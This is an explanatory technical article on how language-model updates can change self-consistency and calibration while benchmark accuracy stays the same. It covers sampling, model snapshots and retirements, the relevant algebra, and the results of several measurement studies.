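# How a model update can reduce self-consistency and calibration while accuracy stays the same

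## Model updates, repeated answers and confidence

A large language model is a program that has learned from a great deal of text to continue any text it receives. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google sell access to these models through chat products and through APIs, which let other software send a model a request and get text back. These companies often replace their models. A model update replaces one version of a model with another behind the same product or task, whether or not the provider announces it.

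Providers and customers tend to judge an update by the model's accuracy on a benchmark, a fixed set of questions with known answers. But an update can change the model's self-consistency and calibration while accuracy stays the same. Self-consistency is how often the model gives the same answer when someone repeats a question, and calibration is how well its confidence matches how often it is right.

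### How one question gets several answers

Given some text, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, which may be a word or part of one. The textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) gives the example of "So long and thanks for", where a model assigns "all" a probability of 44%, "the" 33%, "your" 15% and "that" 8%. To produce text, the software picks one of these words, adds it to the phrase, and has the model compute new probabilities for the next word. Answering a question works the same way. After the question of who wrote *The Origin of Species*, a decent model puts a high probability on "Charles", and once "Charles" has been added, on "Darwin".

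The model picks each word by a weighted lottery, called sampling. In a hundred runs of the phrase, "all" should be picked about 44 times. Each chosen word becomes part of the text from which the model computes the next probabilities, so a small early difference can grow. If an unchanged model starts an arithmetic problem differently on two runs, it may reach different answers.

A setting called temperature controls how strongly the lottery favours the likeliest words. As the tutorial site Real Python explains, the software divides the model's raw scores by the temperature before it turns them into probabilities. A low temperature stretches the gaps between words and a high one flattens them. If the textbook's four probabilities are those at temperature 1, simple arithmetic gives the others:

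| Temperature | "all" | "the" | "your" | "that" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 95% | 5% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 0.5 | 58% | 33% | 7% | 2% |
| 1 | 44% | 33% | 15% | 8% |
| 2 | 35% | 30% | 20% | 15% |

Even at a temperature of 0.1, the second word still comes up about once in twenty runs. At zero, the software takes the most likely word each time, so the output should be the same every time. In practice it can still vary, as Ma, Yang and Kästner (2024) point out in *(Why) Is My Prompt Getting Worse?* and Real Python also warns. Model developer Cohere therefore goes too far when it says in its help page *Temperature* that the output will be fixed.

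Developers cannot set the temperature on some of the newest models, so they get the amount of variation the provider has chosen. According to OpenAI's *Changelog*, GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, does not accept a custom temperature. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* records that the company removed the parameter from the version of its API dated 21 October 2026, which returns an error for any request that includes it.

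### Snapshots, moving names and retirements

A snapshot is a fixed version of a model, usually with a date in its name, such as claude-sonnet-4-5-20250929. Many providers also offer aliases, which are general names that they can point to a newer snapshot at any time. An alias can look just like the name of a snapshot. Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning* explains that claude-sonnet-4-5 is an alias for the most recent dated snapshot of that model, whereas claude-sonnet-4-6 is itself a snapshot and will never point to anything else. The company changed its naming scheme between the two, and it describes confusion about this as common.

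OpenAI's chat-latest alias points to the model that ChatGPT's paying users get. OpenAI logged new snapshots behind it on 6 August, 7 October and 24 November 2026, so a program that sent the same request to chat-latest on 23 November and 25 November reached two different models. Google changes the model behind its "latest" names with every new release and promises to send an email two weeks before.

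Ma and colleagues call an update silent when the underlying model changes but the form of the request does not. Their example is OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo, which had changed twice by November 2023 without any sign visible to developers calling it. In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) made a similar complaint about the whole service, saying that outsiders could not tell when OpenAI updated its models or how each update affected the models' behaviour. Providers have since become better at publishing changes, but nothing in a developer's own code alerts them to a change if they miss the email or don't read the changelog.

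Using a fixed snapshot removes most of this uncertainty. Anthropic keeps a snapshot's weights (the numbers the model learned in training) and configuration constant, but the software around the model can still change, including the code for request routing, safety filters and sampling. The company acknowledges that such changes occasionally produce minor differences in behaviour. Sometimes the difference is large enough for a provider to recommend new tests. On 25 September 2026, OpenAI fixed a fault in how GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna processed images without changing the model names, and advised customers who send images to rerun their evaluations.

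Users also can't stay on an old snapshot indefinitely, at least through the providers' ordinary services. Providers retire old models to make room for new ones, and requests to a model fail after its retirement date. OpenAI has set 11 December 2026 as the shutdown date for gpt-5-2025-08-07, sixteen months after the date in its name. Its policy is to give at least six months' notice for generally available models, three for specialised variants, and possibly as little as two weeks for previews. The remaining GPT-4o snapshots got three months, with notice on 14 October 2026 and shutdown on 14 January 2027. Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice. It announced on 30 September 2026 that Claude Sonnet 4.5 would retire on 30 November.

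The replacement may differ considerably from the old model. For GPT-4o, OpenAI recommends GPT-6 Luna, which is two generations newer. Researchers outside the company also have to finish collecting answers from the old model before it is retired, because they can't query it afterward. Anthropic lists this among the downsides of its own retirement policy, since researchers lose access to models they need for comparative studies.

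### Accuracy, self-consistency, confidence and calibration

Accuracy is the share of questions a model answers correctly. A model that answers 40 of 50 benchmark questions correctly has an accuracy of 80%.

Self-consistency is the degree to which a model gives the same answer when someone repeats the same query. If a tax clerk tells a caller on Monday that a return is due on 31 January, and on Tuesday that the same return is due on 28 February, the caller knows without looking anything up that at least one date is wrong. Matching dates could still be wrong, because a perfectly self-consistent clerk may give every caller the same wrong date. For a language model, self-consistency usually depends on the answer rather than the wording, so two replies that explain a sum differently but reach the same figure agree.

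Confidence is a number for how likely the model's answer is to be right. In everyday life it is what a friend supplies by adding "I'm 90% sure" to the closing time of a shop. For a language model the word implies nothing about feelings, and the number has to come from somewhere. There are three usual sources:

- Token probabilities: the model has already assigned a probability to each word of its answer, and multiplying these together gives a probability for the answer as a whole.
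- The model's own statement: the user asks for a figure along with the answer, and the model writes one, such as "80%".
- Agreement among repeated answers: the user sends the same question many times and takes the share of replies that match as the confidence.

Which of these a user can get depends on the provider. GPT-6 Astra, for example, returns no token probabilities, according to the same OpenAI entry that rules out a custom temperature. Ma and colleagues couldn't get token probabilities from earlier models either, so they sent each input 20 times and used the spread of the answers as a substitute. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, add that people also judge a model's confidence from its hedges, expressions of doubt and refusals to answer, which every user can see but which don't give a numerical measure.

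Calibration is the match between confidence and the observed rate of being right. Weather forecasting is the classic example, and Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense trace the subject to a 1950 paper in the *Monthly Weather Review* by Glenn Brier, a forecaster. If it rained on about 70% of the days for which a forecaster announced a 70% chance of rain, the forecaster is well calibrated at that level. If it rained on only half of them, the forecaster was overconfident. Similarly, 80% of the answers a model gives at 80% confidence should be right.

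Calibration is a property of a collection of forecasts or answers. A single day can't show that a forecaster is miscalibrated, because a dry day is compatible with a 70% chance of rain. Calibration is also different from being good at the task. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense give the example of a model that assigns 70% confidence to every answer and is right 70% of the time. The model is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence scores don't help distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

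Self-consistency depends only on how much a model's repeated answers agree, while calibration depends on how well its confidence matches how often it is correct. An update can improve one and damage the other. People easily confuse them, partly because the agreement method assigns higher confidence the more the answers agree. That method would give the tax clerk who tells every caller the same wrong date a confidence of 100%, although the clerk's accuracy on that question is zero.

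### Two other uses of the word "consistency"

Much of the technical literature uses "self-consistency" to mean a method for improving a model's answers, which comes from *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022). The software samples many worked solutions to one problem (up to 40 in that paper's experiments) and returns the most common final answer, ignoring the working. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025), a textbook, gives the intuition that several different lines of reasoning can lead to the correct answer, while faulty ones tend to produce many different errors, so a majority vote favours the correct answer.

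The majority vote and self-consistency as a property are both based on repeated samples of a model's answers. *Revisiting Self-Consistency from Dynamic Distributional Alignment Perspective on Answer Aggregation* (2025) describes these samples as an estimate of how the model spreads its probability over possible answers. The vote returns only the most common answer, while the property is the share of the probability that falls on that answer. Suppose that 38 of 40 samples from an old version of a model give the answer 18, and that only 22 of 40 do so after an update. The majority vote returns 18 both times, but someone who asks the question once would get a different answer about one time in twenty before the update and nearly half the time after it. From here on, "self-consistency" means the property and "majority vote" means the method.

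The other use concerns reworded questions. "What is the capital of Australia?" and "Which city is Australia's capital?" have the same answer, but a model may not give the same answer to both. Ma and colleagues note that small changes in a prompt can change the output. This is a separate weakness, because rewording changes the input and therefore the probabilities the model computes. The answers could differ even if sampling added no randomness. For example, a model might answer "Canberra" every time to the first wording and "Sydney" every time to the second, which would make it self-consistent on each question but inconsistent across the pair.

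Measuring accuracy takes one answer per question and an answer key. Measuring self-consistency requires asking each question several times, and measuring calibration requires a confidence figure for every answer. A developer whose model snapshot is about to be retired may well measure only accuracy, running the benchmark once on each version and finding that both score 80%. The new version's self-consistency and calibration may still have changed.

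## Why equal accuracy leaves consistency and calibration undetermined

Accuracy is an average, and very different sets of numbers can have the same average. One model may get the same 70% of questions right on every run, while another may have a 70% chance of getting each question right and so make different mistakes on each run. Both models would score about 70% on a benchmark.

### How much room accuracy leaves for consistency

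Let p be the chance that a model gets a particular question right, and let a be the model's expected accuracy on a benchmark, which is the average of p over all the questions. Outcome consistency is the degree to which repeated attempts at one task are all right or all wrong. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the average of (2p − 1)² over the questions. A question that the model always gets right or always gets wrong scores 1, and a question it gets right half the time scores 0.

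The scores in between are easier to read as agreement between two runs. If someone asks a question twice, the chance that both answers are right is p², and the chance that both are wrong is (1 − p)². The chance that the two runs have the same outcome is the sum of these, which equals half of 1 + (2p − 1)², where (2p − 1)² is the question's score. At p = 0.7 the score is 0.16, so two runs have the same outcome 58% of the time, compared with 50% for two coin tosses.

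Older figures for outcome consistency may not be comparable with newer ones. The researchers explain on their public leaderboard, Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, that the formula in the paper's preprint wrongly gave zero to every task with mixed results, even four successes out of five.

The link with accuracy takes three lines of algebra. V stands for the variance of p, a measure of how widely p is spread across the questions:

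- Multiplying out the square gives (2p − 1)² = 4p² − 4p + 1.
- The average of p is a, and the average of p² is a² + V.
- Outcome consistency is therefore 4(a² + V) − 4a + 1, which equals (2a − 1)² + 4V.

Accuracy fixes the first term, (2a − 1)², and leaves V open. V is zero if the model has the same chance on every question. It is largest if every question is either always right or always wrong, in which case it equals a(1 − a) and the whole expression comes to exactly 1. The same arithmetic gives the full range at each level of accuracy:

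| Accuracy | Lowest possible outcome consistency | Highest possible | Chance that two runs of a question differ in outcome, at the lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 1 | 50% |
| 70% | 0.16 | 1 | 42% |
| 80% | 0.36 | 1 | 32% |
| 90% | 0.64 | 1 | 18% |
| 95% | 0.81 | 1 | 9.5% |
| 99% | 0.96 | 1 | 2% |

*More Accurate, Less Human* (2026), which compares vision models with people, derives the 95% row in a different way. Two observers who answer independently, each with 95% accuracy, are both right or both wrong on 90.5% of items. Most of that agreement is due to their high accuracy.

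Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, split the variation in the same way but report the intraclass correlation coefficient, which is the share of total variation in results that comes from differences between questions rather than between runs of the same question. They give the example of two agents (language models that carry out tasks by using tools) that are both right 73% of the time but have coefficients of 0.66 and 0.30. For right-or-wrong results, outcome consistency equals 1 − 4a(1 − a)(1 − coefficient), where a is accuracy, so the two agents would score about 0.73 and 0.45. The coefficient can mislead on its own. If a model has a 95% chance of answering each question correctly, its coefficient is zero because the questions don't differ in difficulty for it, but its outcome consistency is 0.81.

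A success rate can leave a narrow or wide range of possible consistency scores, and experiments show both. In *Agents Are Systems, Not Models*, Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues (2026) tested coding agents on four scientific tasks. They ran 432 configurations five times each on every task, and counted a run as a genuine attempt if its score cleared a low bar. Outcome consistency was 0.99 on a task about classifying DNA sequences, where 99.5% of completed runs cleared the bar. If the researchers used the squared formula, that success rate alone guarantees a consistency of at least about 0.98. On a task about estimating the redshift of galaxies, consistency was 0.73, but only 46% of completed runs cleared the bar, so almost any consistency between 0 and 1 was possible.

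Outcome consistency depends partly on accuracy, although Rabanser and colleagues describe their metrics as independent of it. The first term of the formula raises outcome consistency as accuracy moves away from 50% in either direction, so a model that nearly always fails can also score well. On Princeton's leaderboard of fifteen agents, the one with the lowest accuracy, 16.7%, has the fifth-highest outcome consistency. Comparing two versions at equal accuracy avoids this problem, because the first term is then the same for both and any difference comes from V.

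Outcome consistency also ignores which wrong answer a model gives. A model that always fails a question has perfect outcome consistency on it, but its self-consistency is low if it makes a different mistake each time. Its accuracy on that question is zero whether or not the mistakes repeat. *VLMs Trace Without Tracking* (2026) reports on a puzzle in which models read a sequence of eight colours from an image. When two runs of the same model both failed on an image, they produced the same wrong sequence in 42% to 74% of cases, depending on the model.

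### How much room accuracy leaves for calibration

Accuracy does not determine calibration, because it is calculated without using the model's stated confidence. Suppose two versions of a model give identical answers to every question, and 80% of those answers are correct. The old version states 80% confidence in each answer, while the new one states 99%. The old version is calibrated and the new one is overconfident by 19 percentage points, but grading their answers would not reveal the difference.

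Software that acts on a model's stated confidence would behave very differently after such an update. Rabanser and colleagues imagine a team whose coding agent checks proposed code changes for bugs. The team automatically blocks any change if the agent is more than 85% confident that it contains a bug. After a month, the team discovers that warnings given with 90% confidence are right only 55% of the time, and that dozens of legitimate changes are blocked. Under the same rule, a version of the agent that always stated 80% confidence would never block a change, while a version that was equally good at finding bugs but always stated 99% would block every change it flagged.

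Customers usually can't look up the difference. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked the public reports for nine recent models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. The reports give results on dozens of benchmarks, but the researchers found no calibration figures. They say they may have missed isolated cases.

### Four combinations at 80% accuracy

If the model states its confidence separately from its answer, any combination of consistency and calibration is possible. The table uses figures from the arithmetic above to show four versions of a model, each with 80% accuracy on a benchmark of 50 questions.

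| | States 80% with every answer | States 99% with every answer |
|---|---|---|
| Same 40 questions right on every run | Consistent and calibrated (outcome consistency 1, no gap) | Consistent but overconfident (outcome consistency 1, gap of 19 points) |
| Each question right on 80% of runs | Inconsistent but calibrated (outcome consistency 0.36, no gap) | Inconsistent and overconfident (outcome consistency 0.36, gap of 19 points) |

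An update could replace any of these versions with any other, and the benchmark score would stay at about 40. The two inconsistent versions' scores would vary from run to run, falling between 35 and 45 in about 95% of runs.

The top-left version gives a stated confidence of 80% even for the ten questions it always gets wrong. If it gave 100% for the forty it always gets right and 0% for the other ten, it would be just as well calibrated, and users could also see which answers to ignore.

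One agent can be less consistent than another but better calibrated, even when their accuracy is nearly equal. Two agents on Princeton's leaderboard have accuracies of 50.3% and 49.9%, and the one with the lower outcome consistency (0.55 against 0.67) has the better calibration score (0.74 against 0.69).

### When confidence is agreement among answers

Consistency and calibration are no longer separate if confidence comes from agreement among the model's repeated answers. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) use this method in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*. They count answers that mean the same thing, such as "Paris" and "It's Paris", as one answer and score only the most frequent answer as right or wrong.

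Suppose two versions of a model each have a most frequent answer that is right on 70% of the questions. In version A, that answer takes 70% of the samples on every question, so the model's confidence matches its accuracy and it is calibrated. In version B, that answer takes all of the samples, so the model is perfectly self-consistent, but its confidence is 100% and it is overconfident by 30 points. An update from A to B would improve self-consistency but worsen calibration.

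The average confidence of any calibrated model equals its accuracy. If confidence is measured as agreement between samples, a model whose most frequent answers are right 70% of the time can be calibrated only if those answers make up 70% of its samples on average. More agreement than that makes it overconfident, and less makes it underconfident. A fully self-consistent model can therefore be calibrated only if its most frequent answers are never wrong, so no model below 100% accuracy can be in the top-left box of the table.

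It also matters which accuracy stays the same. Versions A and B are equally accurate if the score counts the most frequent of many answers, but most users ask a question once. A single answer from B is right 70% of the time. With A, the calculation has two parts:

- On the 70% of questions where A's most frequent answer is right, a single answer has a 70% chance of being right. This contributes 49 percentage points.
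- On the other 30%, a wrong answer takes 70% of the samples, so the right one can have at most the remaining 30%. This adds no more than 9 points.

A single answer from A is therefore right 49% to 58% of the time. A developer who ran the benchmark once on each version would conclude that B was 12 to 21 points better, and wouldn't say the update left accuracy unchanged.

The result is different if we hold the accuracy of a single answer equal. In a hypothetical version C, the right answer makes up 70% of the samples on every question. A single answer from C is right 70% of the time, the same as from B. But the most frequent answer is right on every question, so its 70% confidence is 30 points too low. C is calibrated only if we score a single answer instead of the most frequent one. Anyone who reports that accuracy held steady across an update should say which of the two they measured.

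Nakkiran and colleagues found that agreement was usually a good guide to correctness for models that had only been pretrained, but it is a poor guide in other cases. In *Prompt Sensitivity and Answer Consistency of Small Open-Source Language Models* (2026), a study of medical questions, Gemma 2 had the highest consistency on every dataset (0.85 to 0.89) and the lowest accuracy (33% to 44%). The study varied the style of the prompt rather than repeating identical queries, so it is only indirect evidence about self-consistency.

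Task difficulty also seems to matter. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) compares how consistently four models carry out the same sequence of actions with how often they are right. Overall, consistent behaviour went together with correct answers, but on the hard tasks this relationship was reversed for three of the four models. The size of the reversal is uncertain because the scoring marked some correct answers as wrong because of their wording.

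### Whether high accuracy makes both redundant

Rabanser and colleagues argue in an appendix that, in practice, rising accuracy doesn't make consistency and calibration irrelevant, because current models are far from perfect on realistic agent tasks and researchers keep designing harder benchmarks as models improve. They accept that a model with 100% accuracy would be trivially consistent, and trivially calibrated too, since it could state complete certainty every time.

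They argue that two models with the same accuracy, if it is below 100%, can still be very different to work with. If a model fails on the same tasks each time, its developers can find those tasks, try to repair the fault and avoid using the model for them in the meantime. Developers can't do this with a model that fails on different tasks each time.

The objection is partly right, because the gap between the lowest and highest possible outcome consistency at accuracy a is 4a(1 − a), which shrinks from 0.84 at 70% accuracy to 0.19 at 95% and 0.04 at 99%. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* reports a ceiling of this kind for Claude Sonnet 4.5 on easy tasks, where its accuracy was above 90% whether or not its behaviour was consistent. For a task that a model has almost mastered, an update can't change outcome consistency much unless it also changes accuracy. Even so, at 95% accuracy, the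 share of questions on which two runs differ in outcome can be anywhere from zero to almost one in ten, a range wide enough to matter to a company that answers thousands of customers a day.

Calibration can still vary when accuracy is high, because high accuracy limits overconfidence but not underconfidence. A model that is right 99% of the time can be overconfident by at most one percentage point on average. But a model that is always right is underconfident by 40 points if it states 60% confidence in every answer.

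An empirical version of the objection is also possible, since consistency tends to improve with capability anyway. Bartsch, Jorgensen and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Consistency of Large Language Models under Ambiguity*, found this in three OpenAI models. They asked each model to continue a sequence of numbers, asked it separately for the rule behind the sequence, and checked whether the two answers matched. The match rate rose from 67% to 75% to 82% as the models became more capable. But in the last step, from gpt-3.5-turbo to gpt-4, accuracy at continuing sequences rose only from 77.6% to 78.6%. Accuracy at stating the rule rose by nine points, so a developer's impression of the update would have depended on which benchmark they ran. And gpt-4, the most consistent of the three, was worse than its predecessors at judging whether its own answers matched, and underestimated how often they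 did.

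## Measuring self-consistency before and after an update

To find out whether an update changed a model's self-consistency, a developer can follow five steps while both versions are still available:

1. Fix the questions, the wording of the prompt and the settings, such as temperature and the maximum length of the output.
2. Send every question to each version K times, each time in a new conversation so that the model can't see its earlier answers.
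3. Reduce each output to a bare answer, such as a letter, a figure or a date.
4. Compute a score for each question from its K answers.
5. Average the scores for each version and compare the two averages.

The test needs no answer key, so a company can run it on real customer questions that nobody has graded.

### Scoring one question

Suppose a developer asks a model 20 times when a tax return is due. It answers "31 January" 19 times and "28 February" once. There are three common ways to score this:

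- Pairwise agreement is the share of pairs of answers that match. Twenty answers form 190 pairs, and 171 of these consist of two "31 January" answers, so the score is 0.90.
- The share of the most frequent answer is 19 out of 20, or 95%.
- Entropy measures how widely the answers spread. Multiply each answer's share by the base-2 logarithm of that share, add up the results and reverse the sign. Here that gives −(0.95 × log₂ 0.95 + 0.05 × log₂ 0.05), or 0.29 bits. Entropy is zero if all the answers match and 1 bit if two answers are equally common.

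The measures can disagree about how much an update changed:

| Answers in 20 runs | Pairwise agreement | Share of most frequent answer | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| All alike | 1 | 100% | 0 bits |
| 19 of one kind, 1 of another | 0.90 | 95% | 0.29 bits |
| 12 of one kind, 8 of another | 0.49 | 60% | 0.97 bits |
| 12 of one kind, 8 all different | 0.35 | 60% | 2.17 bits |

The most frequent answer has the same share in the last two rows, although the model in the last row gives nine different answers. Pairwise agreement is the easiest of the three measures to explain to a customer, because it estimates the chance that two people who ask the same question will get the same answer.

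### Agents and repeated success

An agent can complete a task in many ways, so developers usually compare whether each attempt succeeds. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) tested agents on requests from simulated customers of a shop and an airline, and introduced pass^k, the chance that an agent succeeds in all of k attempts at a task. An older measure, pass@k, is the chance that it succeeds at least once in k attempts. Pass@k is useful for programming when automatic tests can pick out a program that works, but a shop needs to get every customer's refund right.

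The estimate of pass^k from a set of runs is the number of ways to choose k of the successful runs divided by the number of ways to choose k of all the runs. The estimate of pass@k is 1 minus the same ratio for the failed runs. If "31 January" is the correct date in the tax example, pass^5 is 75% and pass@5 is 100%. At k = 2, the gap between the two measures is the chance that two runs differ in outcome, which is 10% in this example.

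GPT-4o completed about 61% of the shop tasks in 2024, but its pass^8, the chance of completing a task in all eight attempts, was only about 25%. If it had had a 61% chance on every task, its pass^8 would have been 2%, so it must have completed some tasks almost every time. The simulated customer was also a language model, and its messages varied between runs. Comparing two versions of an agent on such a test requires keeping the simulated customer the same.

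Estimates of pass^k are unstable when k is close to the number of runs. *AgentWorld* (2026) gives the example of an agent that succeeds in 8 of 10 trials. The formula gives a pass^8 of 2.2%, which the paper interprets as the chance that eight users in a row have a good experience. But an agent with a true success rate of 80% would satisfy eight users in a row 17% of the time. One more success in the ten trials would raise the estimate to 20%, and two more would raise it to 100%.

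Since pass^k also falls when accuracy falls, *SEATauBench* (2026) divides pass^3 by the ordinary success rate. An agent that always completes the same 80% of tasks scores 1 on this ratio, while an agent with an 80% chance on every task scores 0.64. Averages can still hide losses on some tasks behind improvements on others, so *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) compares repeated runs task by task.

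### Why the number of runs matters

Outcome consistency looks too high when it is estimated from a few runs. If a model has a 50% chance of getting a question right, its true outcome consistency on that question is 0. But five runs can't split evenly into right and wrong:

- In 2 cases out of 32, all five runs have the same outcome, and the estimate is 1.
- In 10 cases, one run differs from the other four, and the estimate is 0.36.
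- In 20 cases, the runs split three to two, and the estimate is 0.04.

If a model's true outcome consistency is C, the average estimate from K runs per question is C + (1 − C)/K, so fewer runs give a higher estimate. Suppose both versions of a model have a true outcome consistency of 0.40, and a developer ran the old one 5 times per question and the new one 20 times. The old version would score about 0.52 and the new one about 0.43, so the update would seem to have made the model less consistent. Versions should only be compared at equal K.

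Using the same K for both versions doesn't remove the bias completely, because the bias also shrinks the difference between versions by a fraction 1/K. Rabanser and colleagues ran each task five times and used the uncorrected formula, so the differences between their scores are about a fifth too small. The correction is to multiply the estimate by K, subtract 1 and divide by K − 1. For the two equally accurate agents on Princeton's leaderboard, this lowers the scores from 0.55 and 0.67 to about 0.44 and 0.59.

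The share of the most frequent answer has a similar bias. If a model gives two answers equally often, the more frequent one makes up 69% of five runs on average. Estimated entropy averages 0.83 bits instead of 1. Pairwise agreement has no such bias and averages exactly 0.5, the true value, which is a good reason to prefer it when only a few runs are feasible.

### Grouping answers by meaning

All these scores depend on what counts as the same answer. For a multiple-choice question or an arithmetic problem, a short program can extract the letter or number from the reply. For an agent, software can check the result instead of the wording of the conversation. Yao and colleagues checked that the shop's database matched the expected state after each conversation and that the agent had told the customer the necessary facts.

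Self-consistency is harder to measure in free text because it is unclear which answers to an open-ended question count as distinct. Bartsch and colleagues chose number sequences for their experiments partly for this reason. A common solution is to use a second language model to check whether two answers imply each other, and to group them together only if they do. "She was born in Paris" implies "She was born in France", but the reverse isn't true, so these would count as different answers. The developer then computes agreement or entropy over the groups. Because the second model also makes mistakes, the developer should use the same snapshot of it for both versions under test.

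### Why answers vary at temperature zero

Setting the temperature to zero removes random sampling, but the probabilities can still change slightly between runs. Computers round numbers to a limited number of digits, so the result of a long sum can depend on the order of the additions. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a post from September 2025, gives a simple example. A computer that adds 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracts 10²⁰ returns 0, because the 0.1 is lost to rounding, but it returns 0.1 if it does the subtraction first.

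The order changes because servers process users' requests in batches. The batch size depends on how busy the server is, and the chip divides up its sums differently for different batch sizes. An identical batch would give an identical result, but users can't control who else is using the service.

The differences are tiny, but they matter when two words are almost equally likely. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) shows a case in which one run gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%, while another run gave "know" 46.64% and "have" 46.65%. The two replies were identical until that word.

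Yuan and colleagues ran four small models at temperature zero on 12 combinations of chip type, number of chips and batch size. With a common 16-bit number format, the accuracy of one reasoning model (a model that writes out long working before it answers) had a standard deviation of 9 percentage points on a set of competition mathematics problems. Two models that weren't trained for reasoning varied by about 2 points. With a more precise 32-bit format, the variation on these problems almost disappeared. Yuan and colleagues attribute the changing order of additions to the timing of parallel calculations. Thinking Machines disputes this explanation, but both groups agree that rounding is the underlying cause.

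Thinking Machines sent one prompt to a model 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different replies. After its engineers rewrote the calculations so that they ran in the same order at every batch size, all 1,000 replies were identical. The fix also slowed the server, increasing the time for a job in a speed test from 26 seconds to 42.

Some APIs let developers set a seed, a number that makes the random choice of words repeatable. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that a seed removes the randomness of sampling but not the rounding differences.

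### How much models varied at temperature zero in 2024

Atil, Aykent and colleagues (2024), in *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings*, measured how consistently five models, including GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o, answered repeated questions. They ran eight multiple-choice tasks ten times each at temperature zero with a fixed seed. They then counted the questions on which all ten replies had identical text, and those on which all ten extracted answers matched.

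The full text of repeated responses rarely matched. On a 100-question college mathematics test with worked examples in the prompt, GPT-4o never gave the same text in all ten runs of a question. Its extracted answers matched across all ten runs on 50% of the questions. It answered 88% of the questions correctly at least once (pass@10) and 44% correctly every time (pass^10).

GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older model, had a median accuracy of 38% on this test, and its ten answers matched on 89% of the questions. GPT-4o's median accuracy was 69%, but it was less consistent. GPT-4o was also more accurate and less consistent on an accounting test. On a task about humorous misspellings of film and band names, it was more accurate and more consistent, with agreement rising from 66% to 95%. A developer moving from one model to the other would have had to measure consistency on their own task to know whether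 it rose or fell.

Longer replies tended to agree less between runs, which fits the rounding explanation because each additional word is another chance for two runs to differ. Atil and colleagues couldn't inspect the companies' servers, but they suspected that the cause was methods of speeding up servers, such as batching. Without those methods, Llama-3-8B gave identical results on their own machines. Thinking Machines' experiments have since supported their suspicion. The models in the study are now several generations old, so its percentages don't describe current models.

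### Consistency by model size, temperature and fine-tuning

In *Small Models Exhibit Limited Answer Consistency in Repetition Trials*, Pinhanez, Cavalin and colleagues (2026) asked a model each question ten times at ordinary sampling temperatures of 0.3, 0.7 and 1. They called the model consistent on a question if at least nine answers matched. The questions came from MMLU-Redux, a general knowledge benchmark with four options per question, and MedQA, which has 1,273 questions from American medical licensing exams with five options each.

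The nine-out-of-ten threshold is strict and somewhat noisy. A model that gives its most common answer 95% of the time would meet it on about 91% of questions, and one that does so 80% of the time would meet it on about 38%.

Results for four of the models on MMLU-Redux show how differently accuracy and consistency respond to temperature:

| Model | Accuracy at 0.3 | Accuracy at 1 | Consistent at 0.3 | Consistent at 0.7 | Consistent at 1 |
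|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 59.0% | 42.8% | 53% | 25% | 11% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 64.5% | 61.6% | 79% | 62% | 50% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 80.5% | 80.5% | 98% | 96% | 94% |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 82.6% | 82.3% | 96% | 91% | 87% |

Raising the temperature from 0.3 to 1 lowers Llama-3-8B-Instruct's accuracy by 3 points and its consistency by 29 points. The same change lowers Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct's consistency by 9 points and barely lowers its accuracy.

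Larger models were much more consistent. At a temperature of 0.3, the three models with 50 to 80 billion parameters were consistent on 96% to 99% of questions, while models with up to 8 billion averaged 69%, excluding one outlier. Pinhanez and colleagues warn that the larger models may have seen the questions during training, which would raise their consistency. On agent tasks, Rabanser and colleagues found that smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones, or more so. One possible reason for the different results is that a multiple-choice test leaves little room for different approaches. In a longer version of their paper, *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025), Pinhanez and colleagues explain that they asked for the answer's letter first and cut off most replies after three tokens, so the models could not work out an answer in writing.

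The study also includes successive versions of Granite, IBM's family of models. From version 3.0 to 3.1 of the 8-billion-parameter base model, accuracy on MMLU-Redux at a temperature of 0.3 fell slightly, from 59.1% to 57.5%, but the share of questions it answered consistently rose from 52% to 63%. Most of the increase came from questions the model consistently got wrong, whose share rose by 7 points, while the share it consistently got right rose by 2. On MedQA, accuracy fell by 2 points and consistency rose by 11, while consistent mistakes rose from 11% to 29% of all questions. From version 3.1 to 3.2 of the model trained to follow instructions, neither accuracy nor consistency changed by more than about a point on either benchmark at this temperature.

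Fine-tuning, which is further training on a narrower set of material, also had mixed effects. The study compared four models fine-tuned on medical text with the models their makers started from. These are the MedQA results at a temperature of 0.7:

| Original and fine-tuned model | Accuracy | Consistent questions |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B to MedLlama3 | 47% to 73% | 39% to 89% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct to Bio-Medical-Llama-3 | 56% to 70% | 70% to 60% |
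| Mistral-7B-Instruct to BioMistral | 31% to 33% | 58% to 34% |
| Llama-1-7B to MedAlpaca | 19% to 29% | 16% to 19% |

BioMistral was slightly more accurate than the original but much less consistent. At a temperature of 0.3, the two models differed by only 4 points in consistency, so a developer who tested at a low temperature could easily have missed the change.

### What makes a comparison invalid

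If the two versions have different default temperatures, a test at the defaults measures the combined effect of the model and the temperature. That is useful to a customer who never changes the temperature. A developer who wants to know whether the model itself changed has to test both versions at the same temperature.

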